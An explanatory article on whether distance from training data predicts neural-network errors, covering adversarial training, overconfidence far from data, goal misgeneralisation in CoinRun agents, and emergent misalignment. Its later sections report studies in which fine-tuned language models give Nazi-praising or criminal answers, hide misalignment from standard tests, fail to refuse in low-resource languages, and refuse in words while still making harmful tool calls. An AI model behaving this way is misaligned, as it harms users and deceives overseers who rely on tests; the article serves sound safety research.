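Adversarial training would give a kind of guarantee if engineers could compute the inner maximum exactly and found it low for every example, but they can't do this for large networks. Around a single CIFAR-10 image, changes of up to 8 steps in either direction give each of the 3,072 colour values 17 possible settings, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different images in total. The search program tries a handful of them. The largest loss it finds is a lower limit on the true maximum, so an error may exist even if the program doesn't find one.

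Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the share of images where the network is both correct and stable, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. For changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best attacked accuracy in the table is 75.3%, while the certified network in the previous section had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. These are different networks, but the gap shows how much of the apparent robustness is unproven. Gilmer and colleagues also list several published defences that later attacks defeated, which is another reason for caution.

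Even an exact maximum would cover only the changes in S. Gilmer and colleagues cite work that found errors just beyond the distance used in training. Other changes alter every pixel substantially but don't stop a person from recognising the image. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, shifting the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 photographs while preserving their brightness can reduce an image network's accuracy to below 10%. An engineer can add colour shifts to S, but S will still omit any kind of change the engineer hasn't thought of.

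### Does every nearby input have the same label?

Adversarial training also relies on the premise that every permitted change δ leaves the correct answer unchanged, because the loss compares the network's output at x + δ with the label y of the original input x.

Even in small photographs, a slight alteration can change which label is correct. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that an attack had made their best network misclassify. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions, and 727 no longer fitted their original labels by the team's criteria. In 39% of those, most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network, because the altered image looked like an object of another class. Three judges from one team are a small sample, and images of 32 × 32 pixels are hard to classify even when unaltered. Still, the attack changed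 no colour value by more than 0.031, whereas the closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart by the same measure. The distance between collected images with different labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a smaller alteration will preserve an image's label.

Human categories can also lie surprisingly close together in pixel distance in larger photographs. Davis describes work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who attacked adversarially trained networks with changes of up to 30 in Euclidean distance. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The changes also altered what people reported seeing, while random changes of the same size had no effect. Davis finds this encouraging because it suggests that the trained networks had learned something close to human categories.

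Training for stability teaches a classifier the wrong answer where nearby inputs have different correct labels. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows this on the two spheres with a classifier that uses only some of the coordinates. For a point on the inner sphere whose squared length is split equally between the used and unused coordinates, multiplying the unused ones by 1.54 moves the point only 0.38, onto the outer sphere. The correct label changes but the classifier's output can't, and a test of stability alone would count this as a success.

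### Is this action good?

The premise is roughly true for most photographs at small distances, and people can check it by looking. In a comment under Davis's post, Wei Dai objects that for the judgement that matters most in AI safety, the premise does not hold and people cannot check it this way. Davis had warned that a function that correctly rates nearly all ordinary actions becomes unsafe once an AI system uses it to search an enormous number of unusual actions for the highest-rated one. Like an attacker, the search can find actions that the function wrongly rates highly.

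To apply adversarial training here, engineers would need to specify which changes the attacker can make, and Dai doubts that they could set any limit for a superintelligence trying to reshape the world. They would also need correct labels for the altered cases, and Dai doesn't think they could use the standard practice of copying the label of a nearby case that people have judged. Two plans for running a chemical plant may differ only in the position of one valve, yet one of them may kill people. A useful distance measure would have to place these plans far apart, and nobody knows how to construct one that does so for actions in general. Tramèr and colleagues proved that, for classification, building a distance measure that always agrees with the correct labels is as hard as the original task.

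The alternative is to ask people about every new case the search finds. Dai points out that this would be slow and expensive, because current methods need so many examples, and that people may have their own adversarial examples. Experiments by Gaziv and colleagues support the second concern for vision, but nobody knows how far it extends to moral judgement.

Instructions in ordinary language have the same problem. "Delete the files that are now backed up" and "Delete the files that are not backed up" differ by one letter, but an assistant that treats the second like the first destroys the wrong files. "Remove every file we already have a copy of" asks for the same thing as the first instruction but shares no words with it. Measured by the number of edits, the first instruction is closer to its opposite than to its paraphrase.

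Hannah Chen, Yangfeng Ji and David Evans have studied two kinds of error in language models. Chen's post on the work, *Balancing Tradeoffs between Fickleness and Obstinacy in NLP Models*, calls an adversarial example "fickle" if a small edit preserves the correct answer but changes the model's output, and "obstinate" if the edit changes the correct answer but not the output. A model trained only to keep its output constant under one-word edits would do well on fickle examples, but it might ignore a one-word change in an instruction about which files to delete, and so delete someone's only copies.

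## What do networks output far from the training data?

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that an ordinary ReLU classifier's confidence in some class tends to 1 along almost any straight line out from the origin. So even if we don't expect correct answers far from any labelled example, we can't rely on the network to become less confident there.

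### Confidence along a ray

A ReLU network is affine wherever the pattern of active ReLUs stays the same, meaning that each logit is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. A finite number of ReLUs can form only finitely many patterns, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions. Each region is convex, so the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

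Now multiply an input x by a growing scale s, so that the point s·x travels along a ray from the origin. It can't leave a region and return later, because convexity would put the stretch in between inside that region too. It therefore visits each region at most once, and since there are finitely many, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

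s · (v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l),

where v_k and a_k are the region's weights and constant for class k. The second part is fixed. If class k has the largest v_k·x, the first part grows without limit, and the softmax function gives k a probability that tends to 1. Only a tie for the largest value could prevent this. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which leaves ties in a negligible set of directions, and they find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this assumption.

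Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.2 per unit of scale. The confidence at scale s is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.2s)), which is 0.55 at scale 1, 0.88 at scale 10 and above 0.9999 at scale 50. A common correction for overconfidence divides all the logits by a constant, but dividing by 10 only moves these confidences to scales 10, 100 and 500. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help, because inputs at large scales have very high confidence.

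The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, and most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. When they moved each input back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

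They also measured average confidence on images that had nothing to do with the training task:

| Trained on | Its own test images | Images from other collections | Noise | Noise after a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.492 to 0.821 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.722 to 0.732 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.738 to 0.800 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.531 to 0.592 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

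The noise consisted of random or shuffled pixels, slightly blurred. For the last column, a program changed each pixel by up to 0.3 to raise the network's confidence, and the images still looked like noise. Confidence was lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but a network that assigned equal probability to every class would have had a confidence of 0.1 with ten classes and 0.01 with a hundred.

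### Classifiers that fade with distance

Radial-basis networks behave as we might have hoped. They compute each logit directly from the distances to the training examples x_i:

f_k(x) = Σ α_ki · exp(−γ·‖x − x_i‖²).

Each example contributes a bump that dies away with distance, at a rate set by γ. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, and let α be the largest total difference between two classes' weights. No two logits can then differ by more than α·exp(−γr²). Hein and colleagues deduce that with K classes, every class has a probability within ε of 1/K as long as

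r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(α / ln(1 + Kε)).

With γ = 1, α = 10, ten classes and ε = 0.01, a distance of about 2.16 is enough to put every probability between 0.09 and 0.11. Multiplying α by 1,000 raises this distance only to about 3.40.

This proved bound depends on distance from the training data. It limits only confidence, so it needs no assumption about the target function. But it has all the faults of input distance. If the striped row of pixels from the earlier example were the only training example, a network with these settings would have to give low confidence on its shifted copy, 2.83 away, but could still give high confidence on the plain grey row, 1.41 away.

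Hein and colleagues left proving a similar result for ordinary neural networks as an open problem, and tried to reduce the overconfidence through training instead. They made half of each training batch noise and trained the network to give every class the same probability on it. For CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, but confidence on noise altered by the search program still reached 0.985. A second version also searched around each noise image during training and lowered the highest confidence it found. This reduced confidence on the altered noise to 0.112 without harming ordinary accuracy.

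The second version also lowered confidence on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263, but confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data, stayed at 0.764. The theorem still applied, and scaling noise by about 45 instead of 8 brought the confidence back to 99.9%.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) changes the architecture to remove the effect altogether. It adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, with a logit that depends on the squares of the network's features. The ordinary logits grow only in proportion to the features, so the extra one eventually overtakes them. In the two-class example, suppose the leading logit is 0.2s, the other is 0, and the extra one is 0.01s² − 3. The leading class still has a probability of 0.87 at scale 10, but the extra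 class has a probability above 0.9999 at scale 50.

Rashid and colleagues tested this on noise multiplied by 10,000, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted all of the noise as familiar, and theirs accepted none. On six less extreme test sets, four of real images and two of noise, the ordinary network accepted 51.1% and theirs accepted 6.0%. A network with an extra class but without the squares accepted 5.7%, so that improvement probably came from the 300,000 additional images that both networks used to train the extra class. The proof concerns only the limit and doesn't give a distance at which the extra class takes over.

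### Drifting towards a constant

In many realistic tests, networks become less confident as inputs become less like the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on shifted versions, such as blurred faces, sketches of objects, skin photographs from other countries and reviews by new users. The outputs tended to move towards a single fixed answer as the shift grew.

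That answer was usually close to the best constant answer, the one that would minimise the average training loss if given for every input. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, which is 10% per class for CIFAR-10. For a network trained with squared error to predict a number, it is the average label.

Kang and colleagues measured strangeness by training a simple classifier to distinguish a test set from the training set. The score is the average probability that the classifier assigns to test inputs being from the test set. A score of 0.5 means that it can't distinguish the two sets, and 1 means that it always can. This is a distribution distance, so a whole test set gets one score. Kang and colleagues warn that the score can mislead. For instance, a test set containing only the snowy photographs from a varied training collection would be easy to distinguish,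 but the network might still handle it well. For the reviews, they kept only test examples that the network had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may account for some of the drift in that dataset.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift towards a constant output to features that shrink as they pass through the network. Suppose the last layer of a two-class network uses only the first of two features, and sets the logit gap to twice its value. A familiar input with features (3, 0) has a gap of 6 and a confidence of 0.998. A strange input with features (0.5, 2.96) has a feature vector of the same length, but most of that length comes from the second feature, which the layer does not use. Its gap is 1 and its confidence is 0.73. In a deep network, features can shrink this way at layer after layer, until the output depends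 mostly on the biases, the constants added at each layer. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the biases together produced an output close to the best constant answer.

Some of the networks predicted a standard deviation along with each answer. That standard deviation grew on inputs farther from the training data, as expected if the outputs are approaching the best constant answer, so smaller outputs alone can't explain the pattern.

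Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered MNIST digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved away from the constant answer and the features grew instead of shrinking. When a network estimated age from photographs of faces, its outputs moved towards the constant answer if the photographs were blurred, but away from it if they contained speckled noise. It predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

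Whether reverting to a constant is safe depends on the constant. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming a class is (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5, so a network that falls back on averages declines to answer. In their tests it did so more often as inputs became stranger, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. The same tendency could be dangerous in a harm filter. If 99% of its training messages were harmless, its best constant answer would be "harmless" with 0.99 confidence, and drifting towards it would make the filter approve strange messages.

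### Two routes away from the data

Hein and colleagues moved away from the data along a ray, which increases the input's size but keeps its direction. Kang and colleagues used changes such as blurring a photograph or replacing it with a sketch, which alter the pattern but keep the pixel values in their usual range.

The two-feature network can do both. Multiplying the strange input's features by ten gives (5, 29.6), with a gap of 10 and confidence above 0.9999. If an attacker instead raises only the strange input's first feature, from 0.5 to 3, confidence returns to 0.998, which fits both the altered digits and the searched noise. The strange input, the scaled input and the attacker's input are about 3.9, 29.7 and 3.0 from the familiar input, so confidence in this network neither falls nor rises steadily with distance.

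*Exactness at Inference* attributes the conflict to the type of network. Softmax probabilities can't exceed 1 and normalisation layers limit internal values, whereas a network that outputs a plain number may have no such ceiling, so its output can grow without limit. But this doesn't explain why a classifier's confidence rises in one experiment and falls in the other, and Kang and colleagues saw the same shrinking features in networks without normalisation. The difference in path fits the evidence better. *Exactness at Inference* also argues that drifting to a constant may be more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible middling answer attracts less suspicion than an absurd one.

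### Straight lines and plateaus

The output of a ReLU network that predicts a number eventually becomes linear along any ray, because the ray ends in a single region where the network is affine. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that this happens almost as soon as the ray leaves the training range. Straight lines fitted to the predictions there accounted for more than 99% of their variation. For infinitely wide two-layer networks, they proved that the gap between the slope and its final value shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray.

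A point can be far from the training data but close to the origin, and this affects how a network extrapolates. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) proved that if the training data lie extremely far from the origin, an infinitely wide ReLU network follows a quadratic curve near the origin instead.

A ReLU network that learns x² between −3 and 3 leaves the training range on the right with a slope of about 6 and continues roughly as 6x − 9. It predicts 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 171 instead of 900 at x = 30. *Exactness at Inference* reports the same test with other units. A network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU units, which are common in transformers, the outputs of 14 of 15 trained networks grew without limit on both sides. Each GELU unit is nearly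 flat on one side and rises in a nearly straight line on the other, but a network normally contains units facing both ways. One of the 14 networks returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

Tanh units also level off, which is why the sine networks of Aguilar and colleagues ended in plateaus. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, proved that a tanh or sigmoid network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast on each side of its training range. They contrast this with physical laws such as the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe both smooth and turbulent flow. A network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulence badly.

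Their own tests used simple functions and electricity data. On a sine wave beyond the training range, an ordinary sigmoid network had a mean squared error of 1.172, although always answering zero would have given an error of at most 1. Combining subnetworks of different depths reduced the error to 0.082. On a tanh curve, which levels off as the ordinary network does, the same change raised the error from 0.0018 to 0.0076. The change also helped on the electricity data, but at the longest forecasting window the improvement was only from 12.2 to 12.0.

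Networks can extrapolate correctly when the target function continues beyond the training data in the same way as the network does. Xu and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network can learn a linear function of d inputs exactly, at any distance, from 2d examples, one in each of d perpendicular directions and one in each opposite direction. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 photographs, that is 6,144 examples, whereas the earlier calculation needed about 10²¹⁴⁷ boxes to cover the same space. So few examples are enough only because the function is assumed to be linear.

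The examples must also cover all directions. When Xu and colleagues held one coordinate constant during training, or allowed only positive values in some coordinates, networks extrapolated even linear functions badly. They compare this to a photograph collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing. Extrapolating curved or jagged functions takes even more information. A ReLU network can learn |x| exactly if the training range includes the corner at zero, but *Exactness at Inference* points out that one trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth can't extrapolate to the other 47.

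We can also follow how much influence each training example has at a distance. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, start from a theorem that Domingos published in 2020. If training takes very small steps, the network's output at x equals its initial output plus a weighted sum over the training examples. The weight of example x_i depends on how wrong the network was there during training, and on the match

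∇f(x) · ∇f(x_i),

where each gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output at that input responds to each of the network's weights. For the one-weight network f(x) = w·x, the gradient at x is x itself. A training example at 1 therefore has 100 times as much influence on the output at 100 as on the output at 1. In a radial-basis network, by contrast, an example's influence fades to nothing with distance.

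Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard size for every input, limits this growth. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks, trained to convergence and averaged over random starting weights, in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. Without layer normalisation, at least one finite training set makes the average output of a ReLU network grow without limit. Adding one such layer anywhere in the network keeps the average output below a ceiling at every input, whatever the training data. The ceiling is a worst-case figure proportional to the number of training examples, so it may be far too high to be useful.

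In tests with small networks, adding layer normalisation made the outputs level off outside the training range. This prevented wild predictions when the target function was a sine wave, but it was wrong when the target was a straight line, which the network without the layer correctly continued. The guarantee of bounded outputs also depends on training, since Ziomek and colleagues show that some weights can fit the same labels equally well and still produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere, even with layer normalisation. Rashid and colleagues note that bounding the outputs stops a classifier's confidence from tending to 1. But a bounded logit gap can still be large, and a gap of 10 between two classes already gives a confidence above 0.9999.

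### Does training density predict errors?

Even when distance gives no bound, errors may be more common where training examples are sparse. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) tests this with a feature distance, treating two inputs as close if they activate nearly the same units in the network's last ReLU layer. An input's score is high if the network made errors on nearby training examples or if there are few of them.

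The score predicted errors well. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, its AUROC for separating misclassified images from correctly classified ones was 0.91 for one network design and 0.89 for another. Discarding the images with the worst scores raised accuracy on the rest from 91–92% to 98–99%, averaged over a range of cut-offs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 70–73% to 90–92%.

Distance from the training data added little information beyond the network's outputs. It predicted errors on CIFAR-10 about as well as the entropy of those outputs, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes. The choice of density measure also mattered a great deal, since a separate model trained to estimate how common an input is did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.58.

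Ji and colleagues derive their score from a theorem, which may make it look like a bound on the error at each input. With probability at least 1 − δ,

smoothed error ≤ smoothed training error + (1/P) · √(ln(2/δ) / 2N),

where N is the number of training examples and P is the share of the total density at the input's pattern of active units. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.006/P. If P is 0.1, that is 0.06. If P is 0.001, it is about 6, which is no limit at all on an error rate. A layer with hundreds of units has so many possible patterns that P is usually far smaller, and Ji and colleagues took logarithms to keep the numbers manageable. They could still rank images by the result, because ranking needs only the order.

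The left-hand side is also an average that includes errors on inputs with other patterns, not just the error at the new input. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that it need not approach the true local error even with unlimited data. The theorem assumes that the data in each region keep the same distribution, so it doesn't cover inputs from a new distribution. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the unfamiliar images that scored as most reliable tended to resemble the training classes. But a CIFAR-10 network can't label a CIFAR-100 bus correctly, even with many trucks and cars nearby, because CIFAR-10 has no bus class.

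In later experiments on simple examples, Guo and colleagues also found a correlation. Accuracy was higher when the gradients at test inputs pointed in similar directions to those at training inputs, and lower for inputs further from the training data. Their distance measure can put inputs with very different pixels close together, but they don't derive a limit on the error at a given distance.

The correlation can reverse when the target function follows a rule that can be inferred from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* tested this with a radial chirp, a wave whose ripples change spacing with distance from the centre. The training data determined the answer at 56.3% of the distant test points for a model that had recovered the exact rule. Distance-based measures rated those points as the most uncertain, while groups of ordinary networks gave confident wrong answers there.

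## How do trained agents and language models behave in unfamiliar situations?

A classifier that drifts towards a constant answer on strange inputs becomes useless there, but it often does little damage. A hopeful conjecture in AI safety is that something similar holds for more capable systems, because any situation strange enough to break a system's good behaviour would also break its skills, leaving it unable to do harm competently. If so, distance from the training data would limit the harm a system does, even where it doesn't limit the system's errors.

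An agent's skills and aims can depend on different features of a situation. Suppose a delivery robot steers by walls and doorways but has learned to recognise the right room by its blue door. In a building where the blue door belongs to another room, the robot will still steer well but will go to the wrong room. The two kinds of feature may stop being reliable at different distances from the training data.

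### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, has to get past monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, on 100,000 computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

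In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent in a new setting but behaves as though it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded. In one case, the reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in the training data distinguished the two goals.

In *CoinRun*, an agent that only goes right will still reach some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that their trained agent reached the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 randomised levels, while a crude program that randomly alternated between moving right and jumping right reached it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck may explain the entire difference.

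The agent could have learned to seek the end wall, rather than to go right, as a substitute for getting the coin. An agent of this type has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward, and the estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. If the part that chooses actions had learned to seek the wall, the agent should have stopped there. In all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, so the two parts had learned different wrong goals from the same levels.

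The agents became much more likely to pursue the coin when just 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 of the 100,000, had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere, even near the left edge, far outside the range of training positions. The varied coin positions helped because they separated the coin from the end of the level, and a distance measure does not give that change more weight than other changes.

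### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training it often had a partner that took the correct route, and it learned to follow that partner. They then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong route. The agent kept following and scored far below an agent moving at random, although its inputs included the penalties it was receiving.

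When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. The conjecture predicts this kind of harmless failure, since doing nothing earns a reward of about zero. But a partner taking a different route led to a worse result, even though it is a much smaller change than an upside-down view by most measures of input distance.

In another of their cases, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the computer had to ask for their values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as though it always had to ask a question first.

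These systems are small or outdated by current standards, and Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure. The results therefore give little indication of how common goal misgeneralisation is, but they are enough to refute the conjecture as a general rule.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training could change a language model's behaviour far outside the subject of that training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, continuing its training on a smaller dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning. The resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models fine-tuned on secure code, or on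 insecure code that the user wanted for teaching, did not show the effect.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model on 44 questions. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields stayed aligned, so the subjects alone did not cause the effect. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, although the grader supplied only a score and no malicious text to imitate. But data written by people produced broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned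 one had become slightly incoherent.

The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

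A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, scores 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Matched models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts scored close to zero. The two newest models had the lowest scores, but the result for Qwen3.8-27B may be an artefact because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged.

The share of coherent answers fell in every model, by up to 26.5 percentage points, which gives the conjecture some support. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so incompetence may explain part of its score. But Domingues and colleagues counted only coherent answers as misaligned, and the models that lost the most coherence weren't consistently the most misaligned. Some of the fine-tuned models therefore kept enough skill to give coherent, harmful answers.

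### Closeness to the bad examples

A test can miss emergent misalignment if its questions don't resemble the bad examples the model was trained on. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were apparently enough to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations, and found misalignment that the standard questions mostly missed. On those questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned for a model trained on 20% insecure code, and 25.0% for one trained on 90%.

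Training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code didn't fully remove this hidden misalignment either. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original study's teaching control data also gave misaligned answers when prompts contained cues from that data, so the control was less free of misalignment than it had seemed. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest of ordinary recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A model can therefore appear aligned on standard questions without recognising that it is being tested, because those questions may lack the cues that bring out the misalignment.

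Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this kind of closeness with a feature distance. Before fine-tuning, they compared the model's internal representation of each of 822 test prompts with its average representation of the prompts in the harmful dataset. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two representations, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

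Prompts closer to the harmful data tended to get more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that evil always fell as distance grew. For the original models it was only −0.07. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer of each network, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For the advice datasets, but not for insecure code, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

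Feature distance helped show which subjects were risky, but it was much less useful for predicting the effect of small changes in wording. When Li, Dai and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, the evil scores for its different versions spanned 50 to 75 points on average. Distance barely predicted these differences, or those between paraphrases, with correlations between −0.23 and +0.07. A direction in the model's representations predicted them better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. But the researchers had to fit that direction to the misaligned model's own answers, so a developer couldn't use it as a warning before fine-tuning.

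### A villain or a neighbourhood?

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous persona the model already learned from ordinary text. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature for such a persona in GPT-4o. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced similar features in open models to stories about villains and domination in pre-training text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of such features throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

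Li, Dai and colleagues dispute that the result is a general persona. They took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced them to 1.3%. They also told models to act evil, and found that on average, how evil the answers were hardly depended on distance from the harmful data. But the models differed widely, and in Olmo, one of the four, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning.

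The two accounts may be compatible. A model could have a villainous persona that becomes active mainly when a prompt resembles the harmful examples, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results. The persona would then explain the model's behaviour, and distance from the harmful examples would help predict when that behaviour occurs.

### Distance from data that nobody outside can see

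Li, Dai and colleagues could calculate a distance because they had the fine-tuning data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise used a model's representations of the test prompts before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. But language models learn mostly from a much larger body of text, which developers often keep secret, so outsiders need substitutes for it.

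One candidate is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Anyone can calculate it with an open model without seeing the training data. However, a request to wipe a hospital's only backup can use ordinary words, so low perplexity doesn't show that training covered the decision the request calls for. Li, Dai and colleagues left perplexity to future work, so their results don't show whether it would have predicted emergent misalignment.

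Researchers can also withhold a whole group of tasks from training and test on it. Domingues and colleagues sorted their 3,202 test items into 15 subjects and left out any item whose subject matched the fine-tuning data. This guards against counting trained behaviour as a surprise, but it only classifies each item's subject as matching or not, and it can't exclude subjects from the model's original training.

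For languages, researchers often use the amount of text available online. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and describes this as a coarse proxy.

### Safety training in other languages

Developers mostly use English examples to train models to refuse harmful requests. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in 12 European languages and found that this training did not reliably carry over. Large models such as Llama-70B kept strong safety behaviour, but smaller ones did less well, especially in languages with little training data.

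The gap can be much wider for non-European languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined the internal signal associated with refusal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of language and model, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the signal they produced in English. Yet the models represented literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the same prompts almost identically, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. This suggests that the models' representations captured what the prompts were about but were not connected to refusal.

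An earlier study found that a direction controlling refusal in one language also worked in others, but only one of its 14 languages, Yoruba, was truly short of data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) added more such languages. Directions from languages with good or partial safety behaviour still worked widely, but those from languages with very poor safety behaviour failed everywhere. Another internal measure, the similarity between two languages' directions, did not reliably predict whether one would work in the other.

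### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A change of format can change a model's behaviour even when the request stays the same. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare models' written refusals with their behaviour when they could call software tools. In the worst cases, models made the tool call for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that about a third of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

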